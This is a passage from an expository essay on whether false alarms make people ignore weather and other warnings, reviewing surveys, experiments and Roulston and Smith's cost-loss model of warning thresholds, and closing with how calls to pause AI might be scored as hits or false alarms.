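| *Cry Wolf Effect?* | People's own rating | Remembered action after an alert | Slightly more action where the rating was higher |
| Jauernic and Van Den Broeke | People's own estimate | Seeking shelter | Less sheltering where the estimate was higher |
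| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy of the system | Intended response to a hypothetical warning | Weaker intention, through lower trust, where people thought the system less accurate |

The best of these measures of behaviour is what people report doing in a recent storm, because they have had little time to forget it, though they may still exaggerate how sensibly they behaved. The southeastern respondents could be describing older storms, and some may have mixed up several alerts. If false alarms have little to do with who misremembers, these errors would tend to make a real effect harder to detect.

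Intentions are weaker evidence of behaviour, because saying that one would go to the basement is easier than going. They can also be hard to interpret. In the southeastern survey, 58% of people agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 55% said they would be more likely to seek further information before deciding whether to act, and 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, so some people must have agreed with both the first statement and one of the others. About 31% neither agreed nor disagreed with any of the statements.

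The Maryland team also found that people reported more relief and gratitude, and less fear and anxiety, after a false alarm than during a warning. Anger did not change noticeably. This suggests that most people do not resent being warned of a tornado that never comes, which may help explain why a high false alarm ratio does not make them give up on warnings. But the questions were about how people usually feel, and a person can be relieved that a storm has passed and still be slower to respond to the next one.

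The Maryland team concluded that forecasters who are unsure whether to warn should issue the warning. Their data support this for protective action of any kind, but less so for sheltering, which the surveys did not measure separately.

Caution can also look like complacency. Many of the Nebraska students wanted to confirm the danger before sheltering, and some never sought shelter. They also tended to think that their city was safer than the surrounding countryside, a local myth that would discourage sheltering even if every warning were correct. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* notes that people often blame complacency when others fail to shelter, although little research has tested whether those who don't shelter are ignoring the threat.

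Checking first can still be a response to false alarms. A resident of Carnation, a town whose evacuation siren had sounded falsely many times, told the science magazine Nautilus that if it went off again she would probably feel a rush of panic but would wait to find out whether it was real. She thought waiting was probably the wrong decision, but she no longer trusted the siren. If she did wait, a survey that asked only whether she had done anything to protect herself could count her as responding to the warning, even though the false alarms had delayed her escape.

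## What do experiments and other warning systems show?

Surveys cannot settle whether false alarms make people slower to respond, because places with many false alarms also differ in other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by assigning people to warning systems with more or fewer false alarms and recording what they do. Such experiments generally show a cry-wolf effect, but often a modest one. Outside the laboratory, responses to false alarms range from no measurable change among air traffic controllers to near-total disbelief in a town with a faulty siren.

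### Salting the roads of an imaginary town

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 psychology students ran an imaginary road maintenance company. On each of 60 virtual nights, each student saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty, so the cost–loss ratio was 20%.

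Most students also received advice from a computer. The researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before the computer advised salting, which changed the number of false alarms. Every student faced 18 freezes. Some students saw only the advice, and others also saw the probability of a freeze.

The researchers scored compliance by comparing these students with a group who received no advice. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference, and a score of 1.11 means students acted in line with it 11% more often than they would have without it.

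| Chance of a freeze at which the computer advised salting | Times it advised salting | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

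When the threshold fell from 20% to 10%, the computer gave nine more false alarms. The average compliance score across both kinds of forecast dropped from 1.16 to 1.05, so the advice lost about two-thirds of its influence. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the researchers called the effect moderate and false alarms a possible "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

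Some of that lost compliance was probably sensible. The lower threshold added 11 recommendations on nights when the chance of a freeze was between 10% and 20%, too low to make salting worth $1,000. Only two of those nights brought a freeze. The experiment can't separate reasonable discounting of these extra recommendations from an unreasonable loss of faith in good advice.

The strictest threshold produced only eight false alarms, and students rated their trust in its forecasts at 2.76 on a six-point scale, the highest of the four groups. But the computer missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and its advice had no more influence than no advice at all. People's stated trust is therefore an unreliable guide to whether they will act.

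Roulston and Smith suggested that a forecaster could win back compliance by warning less often. In this experiment, raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change compliance, trust or the quality of decisions among students who saw only the advice. Showing students the probability as well helped more. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of a decision from about $1,050 to $991. Always following the advice would have cost $920.

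The students played for course credit and a few dollars, and they learned the outcome after each night. At the 20% threshold, the computer advised salting 45 times. The average resident in the southeastern tornado survey would take about 18 years to receive that many tornado warnings.

### Answering alarms as often as they are right

A very different kind of experiment produced a much stronger effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task and sounded alarms while they worked, varying the share that were genuine. About nine in ten participants answered alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were genuine, which psychologists call probability matching. If a quarter of the alarms were genuine, they answered about a quarter of all alarms. Most of the rest answered nearly all alarms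 or nearly none.

Matching wastes most of the value of a warning. Suppose the boy shouts 40 times and there is a wolf on 10 of those occasions. With Roulston and Smith's prices, villagers who always come spend $2,400 on running up the hill and save $6,000 worth of sheep, for a gain of $3,600. Villagers who answer a random quarter of the shouts spend $600 and save about $1,500 worth, for a gain of about $900. If they can't tell one shout from another, they should answer all of them when the chance of a wolf is above the cost–loss ratio and none when it is below.

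If people responded to tornado warnings in this way, only about 25% would shelter when the false alarm ratio was 75%, and a ten-point rise in the ratio would cut sheltering by ten points. The interviews by Trainor and colleagues implied a cut of only about six points, and even that is probably too high. False alarms therefore seem to affect households less than they affect people in laboratory experiments.

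One reason may be that laboratory participants often have only the alarm to go on. In later experiments of this type, when half or fewer of the alarms were genuine, most participants left many of them unanswered. This happened much less when participants could check whether an alarm was genuine, even if checking took effort, although having other work to do affected the result. Someone who hears a tornado siren can usually check the sky, a phone or a television, and may do that instead of ignoring the warning.

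### Paying to avoid a loss

The computer's advice to the road-salting students was sometimes poor. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, tested what happens when the advice is always the best available. In their experiment, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game. In each round, players risked losing 100 tokens unless they paid a fixed price for protection, which was 25 tokens for half the players and 75 for the others. Everyone knew that the chance of a loss averaged 50% over the game. Some players also learned the exact chance for each round, some received a recommendation based on it, some received both, and some received neither.

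The 75-token version is closer to a tornado warning, because the best course in most rounds is to do nothing and a warning asks for a costly change. In the rounds when paying was the better choice, this is how often players paid:

| Information given to players | Share who paid when paying was best |
|---|---|
| Neither | 22% |
| Recommendation only | 62% |
| Probability only | 88% |
| Both | 82% |

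Recommendations reassured people better than probabilities did. When doing nothing was the best choice, 86% of players given a recommendation did nothing, compared with 81% of those given a probability. The results were a mirror image in the 25-token version, where players usually paid and a useful forecast sometimes showed that paying wasn't worthwhile.

Bolton and Katok then estimated how earlier forecasting errors affected players' willingness to follow a forecast that called for departing from the usual choice. Each error lowered the odds of doing so by about 7% among players who saw probabilities and about 10% among those who saw only a recommendation. Practice raised the odds by about 2.5% per round. Because roughly three in ten forecasts were wrong, the two effects nearly cancelled out over a game.

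Bolton and Katok counted any forecast that looked wrong in hindsight as an error, so their errors included misses, where a player was told to take the risk just before a loss, as well as false alarms. If the chance of a loss was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, which fits the averages they report, about nine in ten of the errors in the 75-token game were misses. The experiment is good evidence that visible errors weaken a forecaster's influence, but much weaker evidence about false alarms specifically.

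### A thousand warned, a thousand not

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested the effects of false alarms and missed alarms separately. They recruited 2,000 UK residents online and gave each participant 500 points, worth £5, in each of ten imaginary seasons. An extreme season would wipe out the points unless the participant had bought protection. Before each season, participants saw the probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or higher, and stated the most they would pay for protection. One season, chosen at random, counted for real money.

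A computer assigned each participant to one of three forecasting systems without revealing how accurate it was. About a quarter of the accurate system's warnings were false. The system prone to false alarms often stated a high probability when the true one was low, so 58% of its warnings were false. The third system often failed to warn. All three systems gave accurate forecasts in the tenth season, so any difference in what people offered then had to come from their experience of the previous nine.

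Among people who received a warning in that season, those used to the accurate system offered an average of 330 points for protection, and those used to false alarms offered 305, about 8% less. The 95% interval for the gap, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is about 6 to 44 points. The researchers call the effect small (a fifth of a standard deviation) and note that the stated probability mattered much more than past errors.

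The participants had good reason to discount the warnings much more than they did. In the system prone to false alarms, the stated chance of an extreme season averaged about 70% when there was a warning, but the true chance was about 44%. Someone who knew this and cared only about average winnings would have offered around 220 points. People adjusted only slightly to the forecaster's large exaggeration, perhaps because nine seasons were too few to detect it. In this experiment, at least, people did not give up on warnings too quickly.

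Missed events led people to protect themselves more, whether or not they received a warning. People used to a system that often failed to warn offered 349 points for insurance when they got a warning and 202 when they did not, compared with 330 and 170 under the accurate system. They had apparently stopped believing reassuring forecasts. Ripberger and colleagues linked lower trust to a weaker response. The British result suggests that distrust of a forecaster who misses events can instead make people more careful, though buying insurance with points is very different from driving to a shelter.

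### Controllers, evacuees and a faulty siren

Air traffic controllers use software that warns them when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined nearly 500 of these alerts at US control centres and judged about 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these controllers ignored genuine alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

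Controllers can check alerts against the aircraft on their own screens, so they can dismiss false ones without losing trust in the system. That probably explains why the result differs from the alarm experiments, where participants who could not check matched their responses to the system's record. It also limits what the finding implies for a household with no radar to check.

Deciding whether to evacuate for a hurricane is closer to a household's decision during a tornado warning, though leaving takes much more time and money than half an hour in a basement. In 1996 two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, threatened the South Carolina coast but came ashore in North Carolina. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, asked residents about their decisions and found no clear sign that the earlier false alarm had discouraged people from leaving. Many people preferred to judge the danger themselves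 and felt that official warnings did not account for their circumstances. Baker's 1991 analysis of hurricane evacuees similarly suggested that most people who had left unnecessarily would leave again.

This is reassuring, but two storms in one season are a short history, and residents could follow each hurricane's path for days. Someone who watches a storm turn away can easily see why the warning did not come true, and residents knew that officials were reacting to a real hurricane.

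Carnation, Washington, lies below a dam. In July 2020 a siren and a recorded voice told residents that the dam had failed, and they fled, jamming the roads. A crew working on the system had set it off by accident. According to Nautilus, this was the first of eight false alarms in four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on high ground and waited for residents, but found that "nobody's coming up". A dam failure would send a 30-foot wave towards the town, but the siren had never sounded for a real one.

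Even there, reactions varied. The director of Carnation's senior centre told Nautilus that the false alarms had left her organisation better prepared to evacuate. Reactions also varied in Hawaii after a state agency mistakenly sent phones an alert of an incoming ballistic missile in January 2018 and took 38 minutes to correct it. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be readier to take precautions next time. These are anecdotes and stated intentions, so they can't show which reaction was more common.

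### Does stating the odds protect trust?

Probabilities may have done well in both the road-salting experiment and the token game because a forecast of a 30% chance of a freeze isn't plainly wrong if the night stays mild, as a definite forecast of a freeze would be. In an earlier version of the salting task, the researchers doubled the forecast error halfway through. All the students made worse decisions, but the decline was much smaller for those who saw probabilities than for those who saw only a single temperature.

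Forecasters who state probabilities can still lose credibility. Bolton and Katok's players lost some confidence after errors even when they saw the exact odds. The British participants saw a probability with every forecast and still became warier of warnings, but those probabilities were inflated, and stated odds protect a forecaster's reputation only if they are roughly right.

Probabilities can also discourage precautions that are worth taking. In an earlier experiment, salting cost 17% of the loss it would prevent if a freeze came. Students who saw only the temperature and the odds salted less often than other students on nights when the chance of a freeze was between 17% and 23%. A one-in-five chance apparently felt too small to spend money on, although salting was the better bet. Students given both the odds and the advice made better decisions overall and were no more likely than students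 given neither to take a bad gamble.

Fields (2025), in *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, a master's thesis at the University of Oklahoma, showed 347 people one of two kinds of warning map. One had the usual solid red outline, and the other used colours to show how likely a tornado was to strike each part of the warned area. Everyone saw three maps, with their own location first near the tornado, then in the middle of the area, then at the far end.

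| Own location | Perceived likelihood, usual map | Perceived likelihood, probability map |
|---|---|---|
| Near the tornado | 5.58 | 6.50 |
| Far end of the area | 4.70 | 3.50 |

These ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7. Compared with people who saw the usual map, those who saw the probability map were more worried near the tornado and less worried far from it, which matches the real danger more closely. But averaged over the three locations, they rated a strike slightly less likely and were less inclined to take protective action. Whether that is worse depends on the cost–loss ratio. A family at the far end of the area may still have good reason to use their basement, and the paler colour may lead them not to.

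Fields did not expose anyone to false alarms, so the experiment shows a drawback of stating the odds but cannot show whether doing so preserves trust over years of warnings. Participants reported little weariness with tornado messages. Those who were wearier reported more trust in forecasters, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect, but the study measured trust with a single question. Everyone also saw the maps in the same order, so some of the decline in concern could come from seeing warnings repeatedly.

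### Does explaining a false alarm help?

A forecaster can explain the reasoning behind warnings before any of them fail. Researchers at the University of Washington tried this with 164 students in the salting task. They told some students how the computer compared the cost of salting with the expected penalty. They told others that the advice would pay off in the long run even if it failed on some nights, and compared this to tossing a coin many times. Neither explanation improved decisions or trust, which averaged about 2.4 on a five-point scale with or without an explanation.

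In a follow-up with 118 students, Bolton and Katok found slightly more benefit from explaining how they had worked out the recommendation. The explanation did not significantly change how often players followed the recommendation, but it reduced the damage from each earlier error by about 40%, compared with about 64% for showing the probability. Giving players both was no better than giving them the explanation alone. People seem to benefit more from seeing the probability themselves than from being told how someone else used it.

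There is less evidence on the effect of explaining a particular false alarm afterwards. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust in both the message and its source, but this is expert advice, not an experimental result. In a study of warning systems for drivers, Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin (2001) linked tolerance of false alarms to being able to recognise what had caused them.

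Explaining a false alarm probably helps when it shows that the warning was a sensible judgement, for example because forecasters had seen rotation on radar before issuing a tornado warning. In Carnation, residents knew why the siren had sounded, and the head of the utility that ran it told them publicly that it had failed them. Because the cause was a broken system, knowing it gave them no reason to believe the siren next time. Nobody seems to have tested this distinction directly, for instance by giving people the same false alarm with different explanations and recording their response to the next warning.

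### When false alarms do the most damage

The effects are strongest when people receive many alarms, quickly learn whether each one was right, and lose little by ignoring one. This was true for both the participants in the alarm experiments and the road-salting students. In an early version of the salting task, where almost 60% of the salting recommendations were false, students stopped following the advice after an average of three nights.

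Low stakes are the least certain part of this pattern, because no experimenter could make the stakes high. Carnation suggests that the danger of death does not by itself keep people responsive. Its residents had only eight alarms in four years, far fewer than any laboratory participant, yet most stopped evacuating. But their feedback was unusually clear, since everyone knew that the dam had not failed. Every alarm had been false, and each evacuation had meant a frightening drive. A few alarms can evidently do great harm if they are all plainly mistaken.

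Feedback about tornado warnings is much less clear, since few households see whether a tornado touched down. The storm that prompted the warning is usually real and often frightening. People can also check the danger for themselves, and those with a basement give up little by using it. These conditions should keep the effect of false alarms small, which is more consistent with the southeastern survey than with the telephone interviews.

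People may lose patience sooner when precautions are expensive. In the token game, errors did somewhat more damage when protection cost 75 tokens than when it cost 25. But mobile home residents in the southeastern survey showed no such pattern.

The order of successes and failures may matter too. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people who saw large forecast errors early on did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. A forecaster who begins with a run of false alarms could therefore remain distrusted long after becoming accurate, while one with a good record may be able to issue a few false alarms without losing much trust.

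## How does lost compliance change the point at which to warn?

Warning whenever the chance of an event exceeds the cost–loss ratio is the best policy only if people's response does not depend on the warner's record. If false alarms make people less responsive, a doubtful warning risks reducing the response to later ones, so the warner should wait for stronger evidence. Roulston and Smith showed that the best warning threshold can then be many times the cost–loss ratio, but their largest increases assume much stronger reactions to false alarms than researchers have found for tornadoes.

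### When some people ignore warnings anyway

If the boy stays silent, the villagers' expected cost is pL, the chance of a wolf times the loss. If he shouts, they pay the cost of responding, C, with probability q, the compliance rate, and otherwise face the expected loss:

expected cost with a warning = qC + (1 − q)pL

A warning therefore changes the expected cost by q(C − pL), which is a saving whenever p is greater than C/L, whatever the value of q. If the villagers ignore half of the boy's shouts at random, each shout is worth half as much, but he should still shout on the same occasions. Poor compliance is a reason to warn less often only if fewer warnings would improve compliance.

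To compare thresholds, Roulston and Smith average the cost over many occasions. They first suppose that forecasts are spread evenly, so that a 5% chance comes up as often as a 50% or 95% chance. The forecaster warns when the chance is above a threshold w. Occasions below the threshold contribute an average cost of Lw²/2. Occasions above it contribute qC(1 − w) for precautions and (1 − q)L(1 − w²)/2 for losses among people who ignored the warning. Adding these up, dividing by L and writing c for the cost–loss ratio C/L gives:

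J = 1/2 + qc(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2

J is the average cost as a share of the loss L. The 1/2 is the cost of never warning, since the event happens half the time if forecasts are spread evenly. The second term is the cost of precautions, and the third is the loss they prevent.

The best threshold is the one at which a small change in w no longer lowers J. If q does not depend on the threshold, the slope of J is q(w − c), so the best threshold is w = c, as in the ordinary cost–loss rule.

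### When a lower threshold loses the audience

A lower threshold brings more false alarms. If forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the false alarm ratio is (1 − w)/2, so it rises from zero when the forecaster warns only of certainties to 50% when he warns every time. Roulston and Smith therefore let compliance depend on the threshold, starting with the simplest rule, in which compliance equals the threshold (q = w). Under this rule, if the boy raises his threshold for crying wolf from 10% to 90%, the share of his warnings that get a response also rises from 10% to 90%.

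Putting q = w into the formula gives J = 1/2 + cw(1 − w) − w(1 − w²)/2. Its slope is c − 2cw − 1/2 + 3w²/2, which is zero when:

w = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] / 3

If precautions cost almost nothing compared with the loss, c is close to zero and the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%. For the village, where c is 0.1, the best threshold is about 59%, so the boy should shout only when a wolf is at least that likely, rather than at a 10% chance.

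The difference is largest when precautions are cheap. The table uses a cost–loss ratio of 1%.

| Response to warnings | Threshold | False alarm ratio | Share who respond | Average cost (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone always responds | 1% | 49.5% | 100% | 0.010 |
| Response equals threshold | 1% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.495 |
| Response equals threshold | 58% | 21% | 58% | 0.310 |

Never warning would cost 0.5, so the standard rule is almost worthless to an audience that responds this way. The higher threshold cuts the cost by 37%, even though a third of events then arrive without a warning. It still provides only about two-fifths of the benefit that full compliance would bring.

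The rule q = w is very harsh. A ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio cuts the response by 20 percentage points, and nobody responds once half of all warnings are false. The telephone interviews after tornadoes implied a fall of about six points in sheltering, and many people in the southeastern survey said they had acted on alerts even though about 87% of local warnings were false. Roulston and Smith chose the rule to keep the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that the real relationship is poorly understood.

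### How much intolerance matters

They then replaced q = w with a more flexible rule, q = w^λ, where λ measures how intolerant the audience is of false alarms. When λ is 0, everyone always responds. When λ is 1, the rule is q = w again. At larger values, people respond only to a forecaster who waits for near certainty.

They also allowed for rare events, since the stated chances of severe weather are mostly low. In this version, forecasts become exponentially less frequent as the stated chance rises. The table applies their formulas to a cost–loss ratio of 1%. In its lower half, the average forecast is 10% and only about one in 400 is above 60%.

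| Forecasts | Intolerance (λ) | Best threshold | Cost saved compared with a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.2 | 30% | 52% |
| Spread evenly | 1 | 58% | 37% |
| Spread evenly | 3 | 78% | 18% |
| Mostly low | 0.2 | 6% | 17% |
| Mostly low | 1 | 17% | 7% |
| Mostly low | 3 | 38% | Under 1% |

Roulston and Smith found the largest saving, just over 50%, when high forecasts were common and λ was about 0.2. At that level of intolerance, false alarms reduce compliance enough for the standard rule to do real harm, but a higher threshold can still win people back. When people are very intolerant and confident forecasts are rare, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because people ignore doubtful warnings and the forecaster can seldom issue confident ones. The saving also shrinks as precautions become more expensive. It is at most about 30% when the cost–loss ratio is 10%,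 and it is small at 50%, where the standard threshold is already high.

The tornado surveys suggest a much smaller adjustment than most of these. If forecasts are mostly low, as in the lower half of the table, a 15% threshold gives a false alarm ratio of 75%. If 37% of people shelter at that ratio, and sheltering falls by six percentage points for every ten-point rise in the ratio, as the telephone interviews implied, then the best threshold for a cost–loss ratio of 1% is about 3.5%. Using it saves less than 1% compared with warning at 1%. The southeastern survey found no fall in response, which would leave the best threshold at 1%.

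This calculation extrapolates the interview results beyond the false alarm ratios they came from, and its distribution of forecasts is invented. But it shows that a false-alarm effect can be real without being a good reason to warn much less often. If a forecaster accepts more false alarms, fewer people heed each warning, but those who still do get warnings of events the forecaster would otherwise have missed.

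### The Met Office's 60% threshold

Roulston and Smith compared their 58% with a threshold once used by the Met Office, the UK's national weather service. The Met Office issued "early warnings" of severe weather up to five days ahead if the chance of it somewhere in the UK was at least 60%. Severe weather included gusts of 70 miles an hour or 15 millimetres of rain in three hours. Precautions against such weather are often cheap compared with the damage, so the ordinary rule would give a much lower threshold. Roulston and Smith suggested that imperfect compliance might justify the higher one.

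If so, forecasters were assuming a public very intolerant of false alarms. Roulston and Smith estimate that a 60% threshold implies a λ above 1, and perhaps above 3 given how rare severe weather is. For a public this intolerant, raising the threshold saves less than 5% of the expected cost, so the 60% rule achieved little even under the assumptions that best justify it.

The 60% threshold also had a serious drawback. At the time, Met Office researchers Mylne and Legg expected it to miss many events. Their paper, *Early Warnings of Severe Weather from the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, tested a system that runs a weather model many times from slightly different starting points and counts how many runs produce severe weather. They argued that most runs drift back towards ordinary conditions, so severe weather several days ahead nearly always has a low probability. Even a day before the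 storms that hit France and Germany in December 1999, only a small proportion of runs predicted severe storms. In practice, forecasters rarely issued early warnings more than 36 hours ahead.

The 60% rule may have had little to do with crying wolf. The Met Office also issued "flash warnings" at very short range, when forecasters were nearly certain. Forecasters lose less by waiting if they can warn later with better information, an option Roulston and Smith do not include. The 60% also referred to the whole country. When the national figure reached 60%, a household in Cornwall might have faced only a 10% chance of damaging winds, so the threshold was less strict for individual households than it looked.

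### Trust that rises and falls

In the cost–loss model, compliance rises as soon as a forecaster raises the warning threshold. Real audiences would take time to notice the change, and tornado households might hardly notice it, since they rarely learn whether a warning was right. Roulston and Smith noted that compliance may depend on the recent record of warnings, in which case the best threshold would change over time. They also noted that people copy their neighbours, so a community's response may not be the sum of separate decisions.

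Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, built a model of how trust in flood warnings changes. Each year a river reaches a random peak and floods if the peak is higher than the levee. Forecasters issue a warning if they think the chance of a flood is above a fixed threshold. The community has a trust score between 0 and 1, which rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a flood without a warning. The score stays the same when there is no warning and no flood.

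The community also has a memory of past floods, which rises after a damaging flood and then halves about every 25 years. The community's preparedness is the average of its trust and memory. When forecasters warn of a flood, the model multiplies the damage by 0.2 raised to the power of preparedness, so a fully prepared community avoids 80% of the damage and a wholly unprepared one avoids none.

Under these rules, one false alarm lowers trust by 0.1 and preparedness by 0.05. The next flood with a warning then does about 8% more damage (a factor of 5^0.05), unless a hit has restored trust in the meantime. In one simulation, false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduced trust, and despite a correct warning, a flood in year 452 did more damage than it would have done in a model without trust.

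Sawada and colleagues simulated 1,000 years at a time, with many different warning thresholds. When they left trust out and assumed precautions cost nothing, the best policy was to warn at the slightest chance of a flood. Avoiding false alarms became worthwhile only if precautions cost about as much in total as the floods. An earlier estimate put the cost of precautions at about 2% of the damage they could prevent. Once trust was included, forecasters needed a fairly high threshold even if precautions were free. The researchers call the future damage from lost trust an "implicit cost" of false alarms.

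The warning threshold mattered most behind high levees, where floods were too rare to keep memories fresh or give forecasters many chances to gain trust. In this model, forecasters gain no trust by correctly not warning, so a forecaster of rare events can lose trust through false alarms and wait decades to regain it.

More accurate forecasts also made the best threshold more sensitive to how people react to errors. When Sawada and colleagues made a false alarm reduce trust eight times as much as a miss, the best threshold rose, and it rose more when forecasts were accurate. They conclude that forecasters should improve their accuracy first and only then adjust their threshold to protect trust.

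The researchers had no data on how much trust people gain or lose, and the amounts they chose do not fit tornado warnings. With three false alarms for every hit, trust would lose 0.3 and regain 0.1 over every four warnings, even with no misses, and would soon fall to zero. Americans have lived with roughly that ratio for decades, and many still respond. Hits probably count for more than false alarms, or people judge warnings by something other than whether the event occurred. The researchers say their results do not show that the cry-wolf effect exists.

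They also suggest why field studies disagree. Near the best threshold, small changes hardly affect total losses, because fewer false alarms come with more misses. If a country's forecasters already warn at about the right point, comparing regions may reveal little. This could help explain a weak pattern in casualties, but it is less convincing for surveys of people who received a warning, which measure the response to warnings and leave out the damage from misses. Sawada and colleagues recommend following the same communities over time instead, to see how they respond to particular hits and false alarms.

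### When the warner has other interests

An audience can discount warnings even if it remembers no false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) analyses a game between an authority, such as a building manager, and someone who may have to evacuate. The authority sees a signal from an imperfect detector and decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee knows how accurate the detector is but not what it showed, and decides whether to obey. Each loses something if the evacuee leaves, and the authority also loses something by giving the order.

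Suppose the threat is real on 10% of occasions and the detector is right 80% of the time. The chance of a real threat is about 31% after the detector signals danger and about 3% after it gives the all-clear. An office worker with an urgent deadline thinks leaving is worthwhile only if that chance is above 20%. The manager cares less about lost work, which she considers 1% as bad as the harm she fears. She considers the trouble of giving the order 0.5% as bad as that harm, so she wants the worker to leave whenever the chance is above 1.5%.

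If the manager gave the order only when the detector signalled danger, the worker would always obey, since the 31% chance of a threat is above the worker's 20% threshold. But if she could count on obedience, she would also want to give the order after an all-clear, since the 3% chance of a threat is still above her own 1.5% threshold. If she gave it every time, an order would mean only a 10% chance of a threat, and the worker would ignore it.

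In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing course, the manager gives the order after every danger signal and after about 22% of all-clears, and the worker obeys about 29% of orders. The worker therefore escapes only about a quarter of real threats. The manager would do better if she could credibly promise to follow the detector, ordering only when it signals danger, and the worker would then escape 80% of real threats.

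Rigos and colleagues show that this happens when the authority wants people to leave even after a reassuring signal but the people themselves would rather stay. They expect no such problem during a bomb threat at a railway station, for example, where a passenger gives up little by leaving and the authority bears most of the cost. At the other extreme, people may value staying so highly that no order could persuade them, so the authority gives none.

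A better detector can solve the problem. In the example, if it were right 88% of the time, the chance of a threat after an all-clear would fall just below the manager's 1.5% threshold, so she would no longer want to give the order. The worker, knowing this, would obey every order. Raising the manager's cost of giving an order from 0.5% to a little over 1.7% of the loss would have the same effect, but Rigos and colleagues point out that this is wasteful. They also recommend announcing evacuation drills in advance, because a surprise drill is a deliberate false alarm and makes later orders less believable.

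The game is theoretical, and people rarely work out an authority's incentives so exactly. But it shows a source of doubt that a count of false alarms would miss. The worker distrusts the manager because the precaution she asks for burdens him more than her, and he would still distrust her if she had never raised a false alarm. People who call for an AI pause face the same difficulty when most of the burden would fall on others.

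### Publishing the odds instead

Roulston and Smith do not want forecasters to raise their thresholds to suit a public that is intolerant of false alarms. They argue for publishing probabilities, partly because they expect many forecasters to be uncomfortable changing what they say to make up for how people respond. They think a forecaster who still issues warnings without probabilities should state and justify his assumptions about his audience.

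The formula for J implies that if the forecaster warns at w, a user who always responds and has a cost–loss ratio of c bears an average cost (w − c)²/2 higher than necessary. If the forecaster warns at 20%, a family with a ratio of 1% bears an average cost of 0.028 instead of 0.010, nearly three times as much, because it gets no warning of many risks worth acting on. A factory with a ratio of 50% bears 0.42 instead of 0.375, because it shuts down too often. If the forecaster published probabilities, each could act when the risk exceeded its own cost–loss ratio.

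This assumes that people can use probabilities well. The road-salting students only partly did, and Bolton and Katok cite earlier research in which numerical risk estimates improved decisions, but by less than they could have.

People may also hear a stated probability as an unqualified warning. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online short story, the villagers run out, find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist. The next day he gives the same odds, and some of them stay in bed. He has lost compliance even though he stated the probability. In Roulston and Smith's version, responding is worthwhile only when the chance of a wolf is above 10%. By that threshold, the villagers would have been right to stay in bed both times because 5% is too low, not because the boy's estimate was wrong. The story is fiction, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common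 it is.

Some precautions also need one decision for everyone. A siren either sounds or stays silent, and an official who closes a school closes it for every family. Publishing the probability of the danger helps people see why the official acted, but somebody still has to choose the probability at which to act.

The Met Office now uses a compromise. Since 2011 it has based its warnings on the likely impact of the weather (Clements, 2025, *Met Office Weather Warnings*). Forecasters place each warning on a grid of impact and likelihood, which determines whether it is yellow, amber or red. A yellow warning can mean that moderate disruption is likely or that much worse disruption is possible but unlikely (Met Office, *Weather warnings guide*). This follows the logic of the cost–loss rule, since a larger possible loss justifies a warning at a lower probability. People have to open the warning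 and look at the grid to find out which kind of yellow warning they have received. Someone who sees only the colour, prepares for severe disruption and gets a quiet day may count a sound low-probability warning as a false alarm.

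## Have calls to pause AI been false alarms?

The Met Office gives a rough likelihood with each warning. People who warn about AI have rarely given odds, and most have not said when the harm would come. So none of the best-known calls to slow or restrict AI since 2019 is a clear false alarm of the kind the National Weather Service counts. OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back a text-writing model comes closest, because the company looked for the misuse it had feared and found no strong evidence of it.

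### How to score a pause call

A tornado warning is easy to score as a hit or a false alarm because it covers a marked area for a set time. Scoring a call to pause AI requires knowing what harm the warners expected and by when, whether anyone took the precaution they asked for, and what happened afterwards.

It matters whether anyone took the precaution because a pause might prevent the harm, whereas a family in a basement has no effect on the tornado. If the warners gave a date, there are four possible results:

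| | Harm by the date | No harm by the date |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers ignored the call** | The warning was right | False alarm |
| **Developers heeded the call** | The danger was real and the pause did not prevent it | Nobody can tell |

Many computers stored years as two digits, and programmers feared that this "millennium bug" would cause widespread failures on 1 January 2000. They worked on the problem for more than a decade, governments spent billions, and little went wrong. Some people now remember the episode as a panic, although the repairs may be the reason so little went wrong.

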